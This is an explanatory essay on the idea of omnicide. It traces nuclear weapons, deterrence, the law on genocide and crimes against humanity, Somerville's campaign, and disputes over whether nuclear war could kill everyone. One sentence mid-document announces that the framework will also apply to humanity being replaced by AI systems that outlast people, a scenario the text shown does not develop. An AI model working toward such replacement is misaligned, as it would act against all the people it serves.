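# Omnicide: the nuclear-age idea of a crime against all humanity

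## The bomb, the law on genocide and the question of a larger crime

Omnicide is the killing of all human beings by human action. The American philosopher John Somerville popularized this nuclear-age word in the 1980s as the true name for nuclear war, and some writers extend it to the killing of all life. Nobody has committed omnicide, and for most of history nobody could have. Older terms for mass killing, such as "genocide" and "mass murder", arose from cases in which most of the world survived and could bury the dead and hold trials. Would those terms fully describe the wrong of a war that killed everyone?

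### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). Counts of the dead vary widely. Robert Bellafiore gives 70,000 for Hiroshima in an essay for the magazine Compact, while Somerville gave 125,000 in the Los Angeles Times article *Octogenarian Coined 'Omnicide' During Lifelong Push for Peace*. On either count, a single bomb had wrecked a city. A war fought with a few dozen such bombs would have ruined the countries they fell on but left most of the human race alive.

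Some writers soon raised the possibility that the bomb could end humanity. Albert Camus wrote of "collective suicide" two days after Hiroshima, and by October 1945 Jean-Paul Sartre was writing that the Earth itself might be destroyed. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, a study of how philosophers responded to the bomb, argues that the suicide of the species became conceivable in practice only later, with the hydrogen bomb, which was roughly a thousand times more powerful, and the large matching arsenals of the mid-1960s.

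A hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb uses the heat and pressure of a fission explosion to force together light atoms such as deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). This fusion releases far more energy than the fission explosion. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, explained that the new weapon differed from existing bombs in having no built-in limit on its power. Once engineers had solved the problem of ignition, they could keep adding deuterium, which is cheap, and both the blast and the radioactive products would grow in proportion. The carrying capacity of aircraft would limit the weapon to some hundreds of times the force of existing bombs, but this limit would not apply to delivery by ship or submarine.

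None of the eight members who signed the committee's opinions would endorse a crash programme. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright and warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide", a word then five years old. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge, and described the weapon as "almost one of genocide". Both groups also warned of a threat to all humanity, which is a different charge from genocide and one for which the scientists had no single word. The majority wrote of an intolerable threat to the future of the human race, and Fermi and Rabi of a danger to "humanity as a whole".

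President Truman decided against their advice in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. TIME's *What the First H-Bomb Test Looked Like* (2015) recounts that the device weighed 82 tons and that no aircraft could have delivered it. Smithsonian Magazine puts its yield at 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT), which is about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, though the magazine loosely says 1,000 times.

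Lighter models followed, and the Soviet Union built its own. By the mid-1980s the two superpowers had 50,000 large nuclear weapons, by Somerville's count. The total has since fallen a long way. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. SIPRI expects the decline to reverse in the coming years, because states are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

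### Deterrence

Most governments with nuclear weapons justify them by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. For the threat to work, a possible attacker has to believe that enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike and that the defender's leaders would order their use. To keep up that belief, states build submarines and silos that can survive an attack, choose targets in advance, and regularly rehearse launches. A threat to kill millions of civilians thus becomes part of ordinary policy, with yearly budgets and career paths, even though the people who maintain it may sincerely hope that nobody ever carries it out.

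Strategists have argued from the start about which attacks the nuclear threat should cover. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on "massive retaliation", which threatened an overwhelming nuclear reply even to a non-nuclear attack. Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) revisited the early critics of this policy in *Beyond Deterrence*. One of them, the political scientist John Herz, accepted only a strict form of mutual deterrence, in which each side threatens to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. He thought a vaguer threat might provoke the war it was supposed to prevent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arrangement to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. The comparison is a good one because the game remains dangerous even if the drivers have survived it many times.

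Herz and Russell both conceded in the late 1950s that deterrence had worked so far, but they doubted its assumptions that officials under extreme pressure would stay rational and read the other side correctly, and that no madman would ever be in charge. Defenders of deterrence can answer that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a longer record than either man had to consider. But luck could also produce such a record for a while. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a brief conflict in which India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though fear of them may have helped to end it.

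Somerville himself focused on first use. In the spring of 1984 he led a petition asking President Reagan to promise that the United States would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and eighteen members of Congress signed it. He told the Los Angeles Times that the reply was "We cannot give up the option of first use of nuclear weapons." He also said that 81% of respondents in a poll soon afterwards believed the United States already had a no-first-use policy. If he remembered the figure correctly, most Americans did not know that their government was keeping the option of first use.

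### How genocide became a legal term

Before 1944 there was no legal term for the destruction of a people. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, escaped from Europe after Germany invaded Poland and moved to Washington in 1942 to work as an analyst for the War Department. There he completed *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (Lemkin, 1944), a study of how Germany ruled the countries it had occupied. In it he coined "genocide" from the Greek *genos*, a race or tribe, and the Latin *cide*, killing. "Omnicide" joins the same ending to the Latin *omnis*, all.

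Lemkin defined genocide as a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, with mass murder as one technique among many. He sorted the techniques into eight fields, including politics, culture, the economy and the birth rate. In the Polish territories that Germany annexed, for instance, Poles could not marry each other without the governor's special permission. The occupier also allotted food by group. By Lemkin's figures, Germans received 93% of their pre-war diet, Poles in Warsaw 66% and Jews there 20%. Lemkin treated such different measures as a single crime because they all targeted individuals as members of a group, and through them the group itself. In his example, a government that seizes property because the owners have left the country violates their individual rights. If it seizes the property solely because the owners are Poles, Jews or Czechs, it also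 weakens their nation.

Prosecutors occasionally used the new word "genocide" at the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis, but the judges left it out of their 1946 judgment. In *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, a 2008 introduction written for the United Nations, the international lawyer William Schabas describes the UN General Assembly resolution that followed as a reaction to that judgment. The tribunal had in effect considered only acts committed after the war began in September 1939, so Nazi persecution in peacetime went unpunished. Cuba, Panama and India took the matter to the General Assembly, which in December 1946 affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and called for a draft treaty.

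Lemkin was one of three experts who helped to prepare the first draft of the Genocide Convention, which covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. The states that negotiated the final text removed the cultural part, except for the forcible transfer of children, which made the legal meaning of genocide much narrower than Lemkin's. The General Assembly adopted the convention unanimously on 9 December 1948, and it entered into force in January 1951. Later lawmakers have kept its definition, including in the 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the permanent International Criminal Court in The Hague.

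Under this definition a person commits genocide by doing any of five things to a protected group:

- killing its members
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within it
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

The law on genocide protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. A regime that wipes out a political party or a social class does not commit genocide in the legal sense unless it is also attacking one of these groups.

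The perpetrator must also intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part, "as such", which means that the group's destruction must be the aim. A general who levels a city to win a battle, knowing that nearly all the dead will belong to one nation, has not committed genocide by that fact alone, though he may well be guilty of another crime. A militia that kills far fewer people may have committed genocide if it killed them in order to destroy the group they belonged to.

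The Convention applies in peace and war, and heads of state cannot use their office as a defence. It also makes certain preliminary acts punishable, such as direct and public incitement, even if no genocide follows. A law that punished only the completed crime would be of little use against omnicide, because no courts would be left to enforce it.

### Crimes against humanity

The Nuremberg judges convicted defendants of crimes against humanity, a charge that had entered the law three years before the Genocide Convention. The National WWII Museum's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Development of International Law* recounts that the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht and the American prosecutor Robert Jackson wanted a new kind of legal instrument for Nazi crimes. The Allies signed the agreement containing the charge on 8 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Hiroshima and one day before the bombing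 of Nagasaki.

The *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945) defined crimes against humanity as murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and other inhumane acts against any civilian population, before or during the war, together with persecution on political, racial or religious grounds in connection with the tribunal's other crimes. These acts were crimes even if the law of the country concerned had allowed them. The link with the war kept the charge narrow, and for decades lawyers doubted whether it applied in peacetime. The link ceased to be required in the 1990s, when the list of punishable acts also grew. Schabas thinks the definition of genocide never changed because the expanding law on crimes against humanity covered most of what that definition left out.

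The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court now lists acts, including murder and extermination, that are crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must further the policy of a state or an organisation. Extermination includes depriving people of food or medicine in order to destroy part of a population. The victims can be any civilians, whatever group they belong to, and the accused need not intend to destroy a group. The accused must know that the act is part of a larger attack, which the definition of genocide does not require.

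Crimes against humanity still have no convention of their own like the 1948 Genocide Convention. A United Nations preparatory committee held its first session in January 2026 and will hold its second in April 2027. The General Assembly has scheduled the treaty conference for 2028 and 2029, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page.

Outside the courts, people use "genocide" much more loosely, for almost any vast atrocity, and Schabas remarks that this everyday meaning is closer to crimes against humanity. The scientists of 1949 were probably using the word this way. In law, genocide concerns attacks on particular groups, and crimes against humanity concern attacks on civilian populations. Neither definition includes a separate term for the end of mankind.

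### Anders, Somerville and Schell

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher who studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger and was Hannah Arendt's first husband. He fled Hitler, going to Paris and then the United States, and settled in Vienna after the war. From the 1950s he wrote about the bomb in German, mostly for readers outside universities, and he published his correspondence with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who took part in the Hiroshima mission.

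John Somerville, born about 1905, taught philosophy in New York from 1929 and later in California. He wrote ten books and two plays, one of them about the Cuban missile crisis, and was the founding president of International Philosophers for Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide. He addressed the peace movement and other philosophers, including those he met at conferences in Moscow.

Jonathan Schell (1943–2014) was an American journalist on the staff of *The New Yorker*. His book *The Fate of the Earth* appeared in that magazine in 1982, when fear of nuclear war was high in the United States, and was very widely read by the general public.

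Anders, Somerville and Schell worked largely apart and did not form a school. Scholars who place Anders in a group put him with other thinkers. Bousquet groups him with the philosopher Karl Jaspers and the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, while van Munster and Sylvest group him with Herz, Russell and the critic Lewis Mumford. Any agreement among the three therefore counts for a little more than it would among pupils of one teacher. But their terms do not match exactly, so a reader has to check each time what a writer means by the end of humanity.

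### The steps of judgement

To judge whether a deed or a plan is omnicide, it helps to take the matter in this order:

1. Decide what the word covers.
2. Check whether the deed could in fact kill everyone.
3. Decide who is responsible, which is hard if nobody intends the result.
4. Decide who is wronged, and whether people who will now never be born are among them.
5. Compare the deed with genocide and crimes against humanity, to find what existing law leaves out.

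The same steps can then apply to a newer case, the replacement of humanity by AI, in which AI systems continue after human beings no longer exist, whether or not anyone killed them.

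## Deciding what the word covers: Somerville's omnicide

The word "omnicide" was in print almost twenty years before Somerville's first firmly dated use of it, though others have credited him with inventing it. He explained its origin to the Los Angeles Times in 1986. By the newspaper's account, he had come up with the word a few years earlier because he wanted one that went further than suicide, infanticide and genocide. *Register of the John Somerville papers* (Siekierski, 2010), the Hoover Institution's guide to his archive, calls it a term that he coined, and later anti-nuclear writers agree.

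### Who used the word first

In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan wrote in *The New Yorker* that people were now equipped for "a new crime, as yet untitled". He suggested calling it omnicide, "the murder of everyone". *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) quotes the passage in a short history of the fear of human extinction. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024), a much longer history, has a chapter titled "The Invention of Omnicide".

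This date fits the dictionary entries for *omnicide*. Merriam-Webster puts the first known use in 1959, and Dictionary.com puts it between 1955 and 1960. Such dates are only those of the earliest examples the editors have found, so someone may have used the word before Tynan, though his phrasing suggests he thought he was coining it.

Torres's history also helps explain why a writer would want such a word in the late 1950s, when hardly anyone had in 1945. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Physicists expected a yield of about six megatons, but it was about fifteen. Radioactive debris fell on some 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Traces reached as far as Europe.

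In August 1945 Bertrand Russell predicted that an atomic war would wreck all large cities and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages. In 1954, after the news of Castle Bravo, he warned of "the extermination of mankind". Torres holds that there were almost no references to human extinction before that year. This is a little too strong, since Sartre in 1945 and Oppenheimer's committee in 1949 had both raised the possibility, but the subject became common after Castle Bravo.

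It is harder to say when Somerville began to use the word. The newspaper's phrase in 1986, "a few years ago", is probably too recent, because Siekierski records that Somerville helped found a Union of American and Japanese Professionals Against Nuclear Omnicide in 1978. Somerville's archive also has a folder of writings on "Japan and nuclear omnicide" dated 1973 to 1979, though an archivist may have chosen that heading later. It is unclear whether he had read Tynan, but anyone who knew the word "genocide" and a little Latin could have formed "omnicide" independently.

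Somerville was also not the only person using the word by then. Wiktionary's *humanicide* entry quotes a 1979 article by Christian Bay, who used "omnicide" for the killing of everything and "humanicide" for the destruction of the human race. Somerville is credited with making "omnicide" known, though the earliest known use is Tynan's.

### The case against calling it war

Somerville put his argument into an essay called "Nuclear War is Omnicide", which appeared in a 1985 anthology edited by the philosophers Michael Allen Fox and Leo Groarke. Borgosz, in *Etyka i wojna jądrowa* ("Ethics and Nuclear War"), summarised the essay for Polish readers, and the newspaper interview covers much of the same ground. The argument runs as follows:

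1. Every war so far has left most of the human race alive and the planet fit to live on.
2. An all-out nuclear exchange would kill everyone.
3. To call such an exchange a "war" therefore gives a false picture of it.
4. Words that people normally attach to wars, such as "winnable", "limited" and "just", are misleading for the same reason.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The Second World War was the deadliest on record, with 55 million dead by Borgosz's figure, and more than two billion people survived it. Somerville based the second premise mainly on the size of the arsenals, which he believed could kill everyone a dozen times over.

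The third step is central to the essay. Somerville thought that people picture a nuclear war by remembering earlier wars and raising the number of dead. In this picture the human race survives and goes on developing. The name "Third World War" encourages the mistake because it suggests another war in a series, one that would end with a peace conference and be written about by historians. Borgosz adds that such a conflict could no longer be a continuation of policy by armed means, as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described war, because a policy needs a state that still exists when the fighting stops.

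Somerville then turned to the Reagan administration's vocabulary. He took the phrase about winning a nuclear war from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and asked how anyone could win one and have anything left. He argued that a "limited" nuclear war would stay limited only if both sides kept to the limit, and he said the Soviets had already refused. In his telling, they laughed at the idea and asked whether the Americans would hold back if the Soviet Union started one.

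Somerville made a similar point about justice. He accepted that some past wars had been just, including the one fought against Hitler. In the just-war tradition, a war must, among other things, have a reasonable chance of success and protect a good that is in proportion to the harm it does. Both tests assume that somebody will be alive to enjoy the good, so a war that leaves nobody alive can't pass them, however bad the enemy was.

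This last step does not by itself answer most defenders of nuclear weapons, who defend only the threat of an all-out nuclear war, as a deterrent, and do not claim that the war itself would be just. Somerville needs a further premise, either that the threat will eventually fail or that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. He appears to have relied on the first, since he told the newspaper that without pressure on politicians to oppose all nuclear weapons "we're not going to survive".

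In a commentary printed with the essay, Leo Groarke, one of the anthology's editors, agreed that a global nuclear war would be omnicide but denied that a limited one would be. Borgosz sided with Somerville. He thought that only conventional wars can be limited, and that even one thermonuclear bomb would set off a chain of retaliation.

Groarke has the stronger argument. Borgosz may be right about escalation, but that is a prediction about how governments would behave, and it doesn't make a small nuclear war the same thing as the end of humanity. The prediction is also untested, because the only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, came when a single country had the bomb. It would be more accurate to say that an all-out nuclear war might be omnicide, and that any smaller use of nuclear weapons risks leading to an all-out war.

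Another contributor to the anthology, W. C. Gay, doubted the second premise. His list of popular myths about nuclear war included the beliefs that it was improbable and that one side could win it. Somerville would have welcomed those entries, but Gay also listed the belief that nobody could survive. Borgosz called the list inconsistent and thought that both Gay and Somerville had overlooked new research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Although he accepted the argument's conclusion, he wrote that nobody could convincingly show that nuclear war would kill all humanity without explaining what the weapons do.

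### What the leaders knew in October 1962

Somerville's main example was the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy saw proof that the Soviet Union was secretly building missile bases in Cuba. He imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the missiles be removed, and on 28 October the Soviet government agreed to dismantle them. Somerville's play about the crisis, published in 1976, is titled *The Crisis: The True Story About How the World Almost Ended*. Paul Allen III, a philosophy professor who taught the play, described it to the Los Angeles Times as a "docudrama" about how Kennedy "took us over the brink". Many Americans instead remember the crisis as a victory for firmness. Somerville (1989) was still drawing a lesson from it in *War, omnicide and sanity*.

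The charge is that the world came close to ending and that Kennedy knowingly took it there. The historical record supports the claim about the danger better than the claim about what Kennedy knew.

Somerville wrote the play when much of the evidence was still secret. The best-known inside account was *Thirteen Days*, a memoir by the president's brother Robert, then attorney general. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books found it valuable but thought it passed too lightly over the events that led to the crisis. Historians later gained access to secret recordings of ExComm, the group of advisers who met with Kennedy throughout the crisis. Stern based his history *The Week the World Stood Still* on his own transcripts of these tapes, and he stresses that the people in the room could not know how the crisis would end.

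Later evidence makes the crisis look more dangerous than early accounts did. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started "up above", and an officer passed on his order to prepare to fire. The submarine did not fire. Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had decided to use the torpedo, and firing it could have started the war both were trying to avoid.

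*Nuclear Folly*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book by the Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy, reports his finding that the two leaders "marched from one mistake to another", which he blames on ideology and the fear of looking weak. He also finds that both held back from using nuclear weapons because they feared the consequences. Plokhy's account supports Somerville's complaint that Kennedy gambled, but it also suggests that fear kept Kennedy from going over the brink.

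It is also unlikely that either leader thought he was literally gambling with the whole human race. Kennedy's military advisers told him that a single missile on a major American city would cause 600,000 casualties. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, helped to draft the United States' war plans as a consultant. According to Ellsberg, in *Omnicide*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected about 600 million deaths if the country carried out those plans, about a fifth of the three billion people then alive.

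Ellsberg now thinks that estimate was far too low, because smoke from the burning cities would have ruined harvests and starved nearly everyone. But scientists published the first papers on nuclear winter only in 1983. If Ellsberg is right, Kennedy and Khrushchev were closer to omnicide than their experts could have told them. They did have other warnings. In December 1954, Russell told a BBC radio audience of six or seven million that a war with hydrogen bombs would probably end the human race, though he was thinking of fallout. Somerville's title therefore holds up better than Allen's summary of the play.

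### A word for a movement

Somerville wanted people to use the word, and he put it into the names of organisations. International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide (IPPNO) followed the American-Japanese union of 1978. Its founders approved its constitution in August 1983 at the World Congress of Philosophy in Montreal, and the group held its first conference of its own in St. Louis in 1986. Somerville also campaigned for a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, starting in California in 1980 and expanding nationwide in 1984 with the petition that Reagan turned down.

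The no-first-use campaign followed from his argument. If every nuclear state promised not to use nuclear weapons first and kept that promise, no government could deliberately start a nuclear war. Somerville liked to repeat a Soviet delegate's remark to the American diplomat Averell Harriman that each country could wipe out the other, so the only sane thing was for neither to start. But the promise does little to prevent a war started by mistake, because a government that wrongly believes missiles are on their way will think it is firing second. Ellsberg thinks that since the end of the Cold War, a false alarm has been the most likely way for a nuclear war to start.

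Somerville himself believed that the United States should go much further and give up all its nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union refused to do the same. This position fits the claim that nuclear war is omnicide better than no-first-use does, because a retaliatory strike would kill just as many people as a first strike. It was also far less likely to win political support, which may be why he built the petition around no-first-use.

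Somerville's sympathies gave opponents an easy reply. He and his wife had spent 1935 to 1937 in the Soviet Union studying its philosophy. He later edited a journal of translated Soviet philosophy for 25 years, and he testified as an expert witness on Marxism-Leninism in three trials in the 1950s. When Mikhail Gorbachev offered to eliminate nuclear weapons within a decade, Somerville thought Reagan should have taken him at his word. He explained that he trusted no government, including his own, but that the Soviet Union had the same selfish interest as everyone else in not being annihilated.

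The movement shrank as the Cold War ended. Somerville, by then seriously ill, resigned the presidency of the North American branch in March 1991. Howard Friedman, the group's new executive secretary, told members in *IPPNO News* that September's new leadership had to redefine the group's mission because the threat of omnicide had diminished (Friedman, 1991). He proposed to work for peace in general. He meant to keep the initials IPPNO for continuity but left open whether the full name would change. Somerville died in January 1994.

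### All people or all life

Somerville used the word in more than one sense. The definitions Torres quotes from him, such as "the annihilation of all human beings by some human beings", concern only human beings. The 1986 newspaper article first explains omnicide as the killing of all humans and a few lines later as the killing of all life. Merriam-Webster lists both meanings, while Dictionary.com lists only the eradication of all life by human activity.

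Writers on nuclear war often slide between the two senses. Borgosz begins with the collective killing of humanity and then, in the same sentence, goes further with a Polish word he coined that means "life-killing". In *Preventing Omnicide*, David Krieger (2009), the president of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, explicitly chooses the wider sense and asks readers to imagine a world with no people, animals or trees. Yet most of what he then mourns is human: friendships, poems, songs, and anyone to look at the mountains or remember the past.

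The wider sense, the killing of all life, is very hard to meet, because bacteria live deep in rock and around vents on the ocean floor, and no known weapon would reach them all. It would also exclude a war that killed every human being but left the insects alive, which is odd for a term invented to describe nuclear war. The narrower sense avoids this problem, and it lets us ask separately how much other life would die and whether that would be a further wrong. Bay's "humanicide" would have marked the difference clearly, but hardly anyone adopted it.

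Some people still have good reason to prefer the wider sense. In the first days of 2020, while bushfires were burning across Australia, the sociologist Danielle Celermajer looked for one word to cover the deaths of people, animals, trees, insects, fungi and rivers. In her essay in The Jewish Independent, she recalls how Lemkin had searched for "genocide". She considers "ecocide", the killing of ecosystems, but decides that what is happening is something more, "the killing of everything". A definition limited to human deaths would leave out most of the victims she had in mind.

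Her use of the word differs from Somerville's in other ways too. The fires did not kill everything, and she was describing a process already under way, with many causes and no single moment of decision. Somerville meant an act that a few leaders could complete in an afternoon. A writer who uses "omnicide" when discussing the climate does not necessarily expect human extinction.

### Completed killing, attempt and threat

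Omnicide has never happened, so writers apply the word to plans, weapons and dangers. They often also apply it to disasters that would leave some people alive.

Ellsberg credits Somerville with the term and uses it as a title, but he concedes that nuclear war probably would not "kill every last human". He argues that the American and Russian war machines would come close enough to deserve the name "Doomsday Machine". John Scales Avery is less careful in *Nuclear Weapons An Absolute Evil* (2020). He defines omnicide as "the death of all" and says that nuclear war potentially involves it because it would destroy civilisation and much of the biosphere, but that destruction could still leave some people and other life alive.

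The difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters, even though the suffering would be almost the same. If a few thousand people survived, they might have descendants, and humanity would continue. In criminal law, a man who shoots at someone and misses has not committed homicide, though he may be guilty of attempted murder. Similarly, someone who released a disease to kill everyone, and killed all but ten thousand, would have attempted omnicide. A government that took a large chance of killing everyone while pursuing some other goal would have risked omnicide. Keeping these descriptions separate lets a writer condemn the act without exaggerating the death toll.

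Applying the word to weapons requires similar care. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote of "omnicidal weapons" first shown at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those two bombs could not have ended the human species. The description fits the later arsenals better, if it fits any. Krieger goes further, describing mutual assured destruction, the form of deterrence in which each side can destroy the other, as "the threat of omnicide in the name of security". He may be right about what would follow if deterrence failed. But threatening omnicide is different from committing it, and a judgement on deterrence has to weigh the threat against whatever it prevents.

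According to a summary by the Centre for Suicide Prevention, one book moved the word further still, defining omnicide as "world-wide numbness to the nuclear threat of annihilation" and linking this numbness to drug abuse, domestic violence and suicide among the young. Somerville had also noticed that talk of omnicide leaves people numb, but he treated this as an effect on the audience. Defining omnicide as the numbness itself leaves no word for what people are numb to.

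### Murder or suicide

Tynan called omnicide murder, while Camus and Russell, who did not have the word, had both written of suicide. Krieger describes it as both "suicide for all" and the genocide of humanity. These descriptions imply different views of who is to blame. If humanity is killing itself, everyone shares the responsibility, and Krieger does say that ending the threat is the task of all people now alive. But if some people are murdering the rest, the first step is to identify those responsible.

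Somerville's definitions come closer to the facts of a nuclear war. One that Torres quotes defines omnicide as "some humans killing all humans including themselves", which makes it a murder-suicide. The few people who gave the orders would die by their own act, while almost everyone else would be killed without having agreed to it, including people in countries that never had nuclear weapons. "Collective suicide" hides this difference because it implies a joint decision, which humanity as a whole has no way of making.

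"Murder" normally implies intent, and some writers include intent in their definition of omnicide. The *omnicide* entry in the dictionary of the radio programme A Way with Words quotes a 2006 article by Lauren Moret in which the word means a "relatively swift, deliberately induced end" to history, culture, reproduction and memory. *International criminal law and the future of humanity*, which proposes omnicide as a legal offence, likewise defines it as the intentional destruction of humanity. Under these definitions, a nuclear war that began with a false alarm and killed everyone would not count as omnicide, although it is one of the cases that Somerville's followers most feared.

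Celermajer expects a related objection to her use of the word for the fires, that such deaths are not a "-cide". But the suffix does not always imply intent. "Homicide" covers manslaughter and killing in self-defence as well as murder, and requires only that one person caused another's death. If omnicide works the same way, it requires that human action kill everyone, but no particular state of mind. An accidental nuclear war that killed everyone would then count as omnicide, and a court or a philosopher could still ask how much the people responsible were to blame. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would not count, though people sometimes use "omnicide" loosely for extinction from any cause.

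### Is omnicide only a slogan?

Somerville spread the word through petitions and campaign groups, and he used it to win arguments quickly. In a passage that Merriam-Webster quotes, he asks whether anyone would argue that omnicide is patriotic, profitable or in the national interest, and says that the answers are obvious. They are obvious only because he has already replaced "nuclear war" with a word that means the death of everyone. An official who believed that a nuclear war could stay small would not accept the replacement, and the questions give no reason to accept it.

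Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, treated the idea with contempt. When Ellsberg questioned him in 1982, he insisted that thermonuclear weapons could not kill more than a quarter of the earth's population. The group needed a new mission when the superpower rivalry ended, which also supports the critics, since the usefulness of an analytical term should not depend on such a rivalry.

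Some of this proves little, because Lemkin was a campaigner too. He worked for years to persuade governments to make genocide a crime, and lawyers now use his word every day to argue about evidence. The language on the other side was hardly neutral either. The term "limited nuclear war" assumes that somebody can enforce the limits, and Somerville's complaint about "war" was that using an ordinary word settled the matter without argument. Other people also saw a need for a new word. The Los Angeles Times' *Naming the nightmare*, a column from October 1986, took up a request from a Mr Willens for a word for life on top of a pile of bombs. The columnist was not sure he could invent a good one.

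A better test is whether people who reject the campaign can still use the word to say what they think. They can. Teller held that hydrogen bombs could not cause omnicide. Friedman wrote, while an officer of Somerville's own organisation, that the threat of omnicide had diminished. Torres uses the word freely but believes that the old fears of extinction through nuclear war were overblown. All three would readily agree on what the word means.

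The objection does succeed against the sentence that made the word famous, "Nuclear war is omnicide." That sentence contains a claim about how many people would die, although it looks like a definition, and a definition can't make that claim true. Somerville and Teller disagreed about the number of deaths, and only evidence about blast, fallout, smoke and food supplies can show which of them was closer.

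## Checking whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Somerville's claim that nuclear war is omnicide holds only if such a war could kill everyone. He thought the arsenals of the 1980s could do so a dozen times over. Nobel Peace Prize winner Philip Noel-Baker made a similar claim in 1971, writing that American and Soviet stockpiles could exterminate mankind three or four times over, or by some accounts ten.

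### The overkill sum

Such figures seem to come from scaling up the deaths at Hiroshima, according to Brian Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*. The sum is easy to repeat with Somerville's count of the Hiroshima dead and the 20,000 megatons that Schell gave for the world's arsenals:

1. The Hiroshima bomb killed 125,000 people with about 15 kilotons, or roughly 8,333 people per kiloton.
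2. The world's arsenals held 20,000 megatons, which is 20 million kilotons.
3. At 8,333 deaths per kiloton, they could kill about 167 billion people.
4. With a world population of five billion, that is enough to kill everyone about 33 times.

The arithmetic is correct, but deaths do not rise in proportion to explosive power. Blast spreads upwards as well as outwards, so the distance at which it destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of the bomb's power. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys buildings ten times as far away and wrecks about 100 times the area. If the 20,000 megatons were divided into one-megaton warheads, each would have 67 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb but wreck only about 16 times the area. This correction alone reduces the answer from 33 to about 8. The correction is slightly too large, because the heat from large bombs reaches further than the blast.

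The remaining excess comes from assuming that every bomb hits a new city as crowded as Hiroshima. By Martin's figures, a 13-megaton bomb on Hiroshima would have killed at most the 250,000 people who were there, but the overkill calculation gives 130 million deaths, more than the population of Japan. Martin compared the overkill claim to saying that the oceans hold enough water to drown everyone 12 times. In practice, military planners aim several warheads at the same target, and many targets are missile silos or airfields far from any city. Much of the world's population lives in villages, or in countries that nobody plans to attack.

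He estimated that a major nuclear war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, about a tenth of the world's population at the time. To kill everyone, a nuclear war would have to kill mainly through its effects on people far from the explosions.

### Schell's case and Martin's reply

Schell looked for such effects in *A Republic of Insects and Grass* (Schell, 1982), the first of three essays in *The Fate of the Earth*. He relied heavily on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the report, large nuclear explosions would put nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere (the layer of air above the weather), where they would destroy up to 70% of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. Ozone blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

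Schell then traced how the damage could spread through the food chain. Stronger ultraviolet light could blind animals and insects, which would harm plants that depend on insects for pollination. The light could also kill the tiny organisms that other sea life eats. In one experiment he describes, an alga dives to escape bright sunlight, but if the ozone were only 16% thinner, it would die before it got deep enough.

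Schell concluded from all this that a full-scale nuclear war "could lead to the extinction of mankind". He added that extinction was not certain, because the two sides might not use all their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the natural world might withstand even extreme effects. He also admitted that he based his conclusion as much on scientists' ignorance as on their knowledge.

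Martin, who worked at the Australian National University and was active in the peace movement, had read the same sources and found nothing to suggest that extinction was more than a remote possibility. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, accused Schell of choosing the worst interpretation throughout. His main objections were:

- Both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with more numerous smaller ones, which do more damage on the ground but put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere.
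- Sunlight at the equator already passes through only about half as much ozone as it does further north, and blindness is not known to be more common there.
- Schell imagined 10,000 megatons falling on the United States alone, when the whole Soviet arsenal was probably about 7,500.
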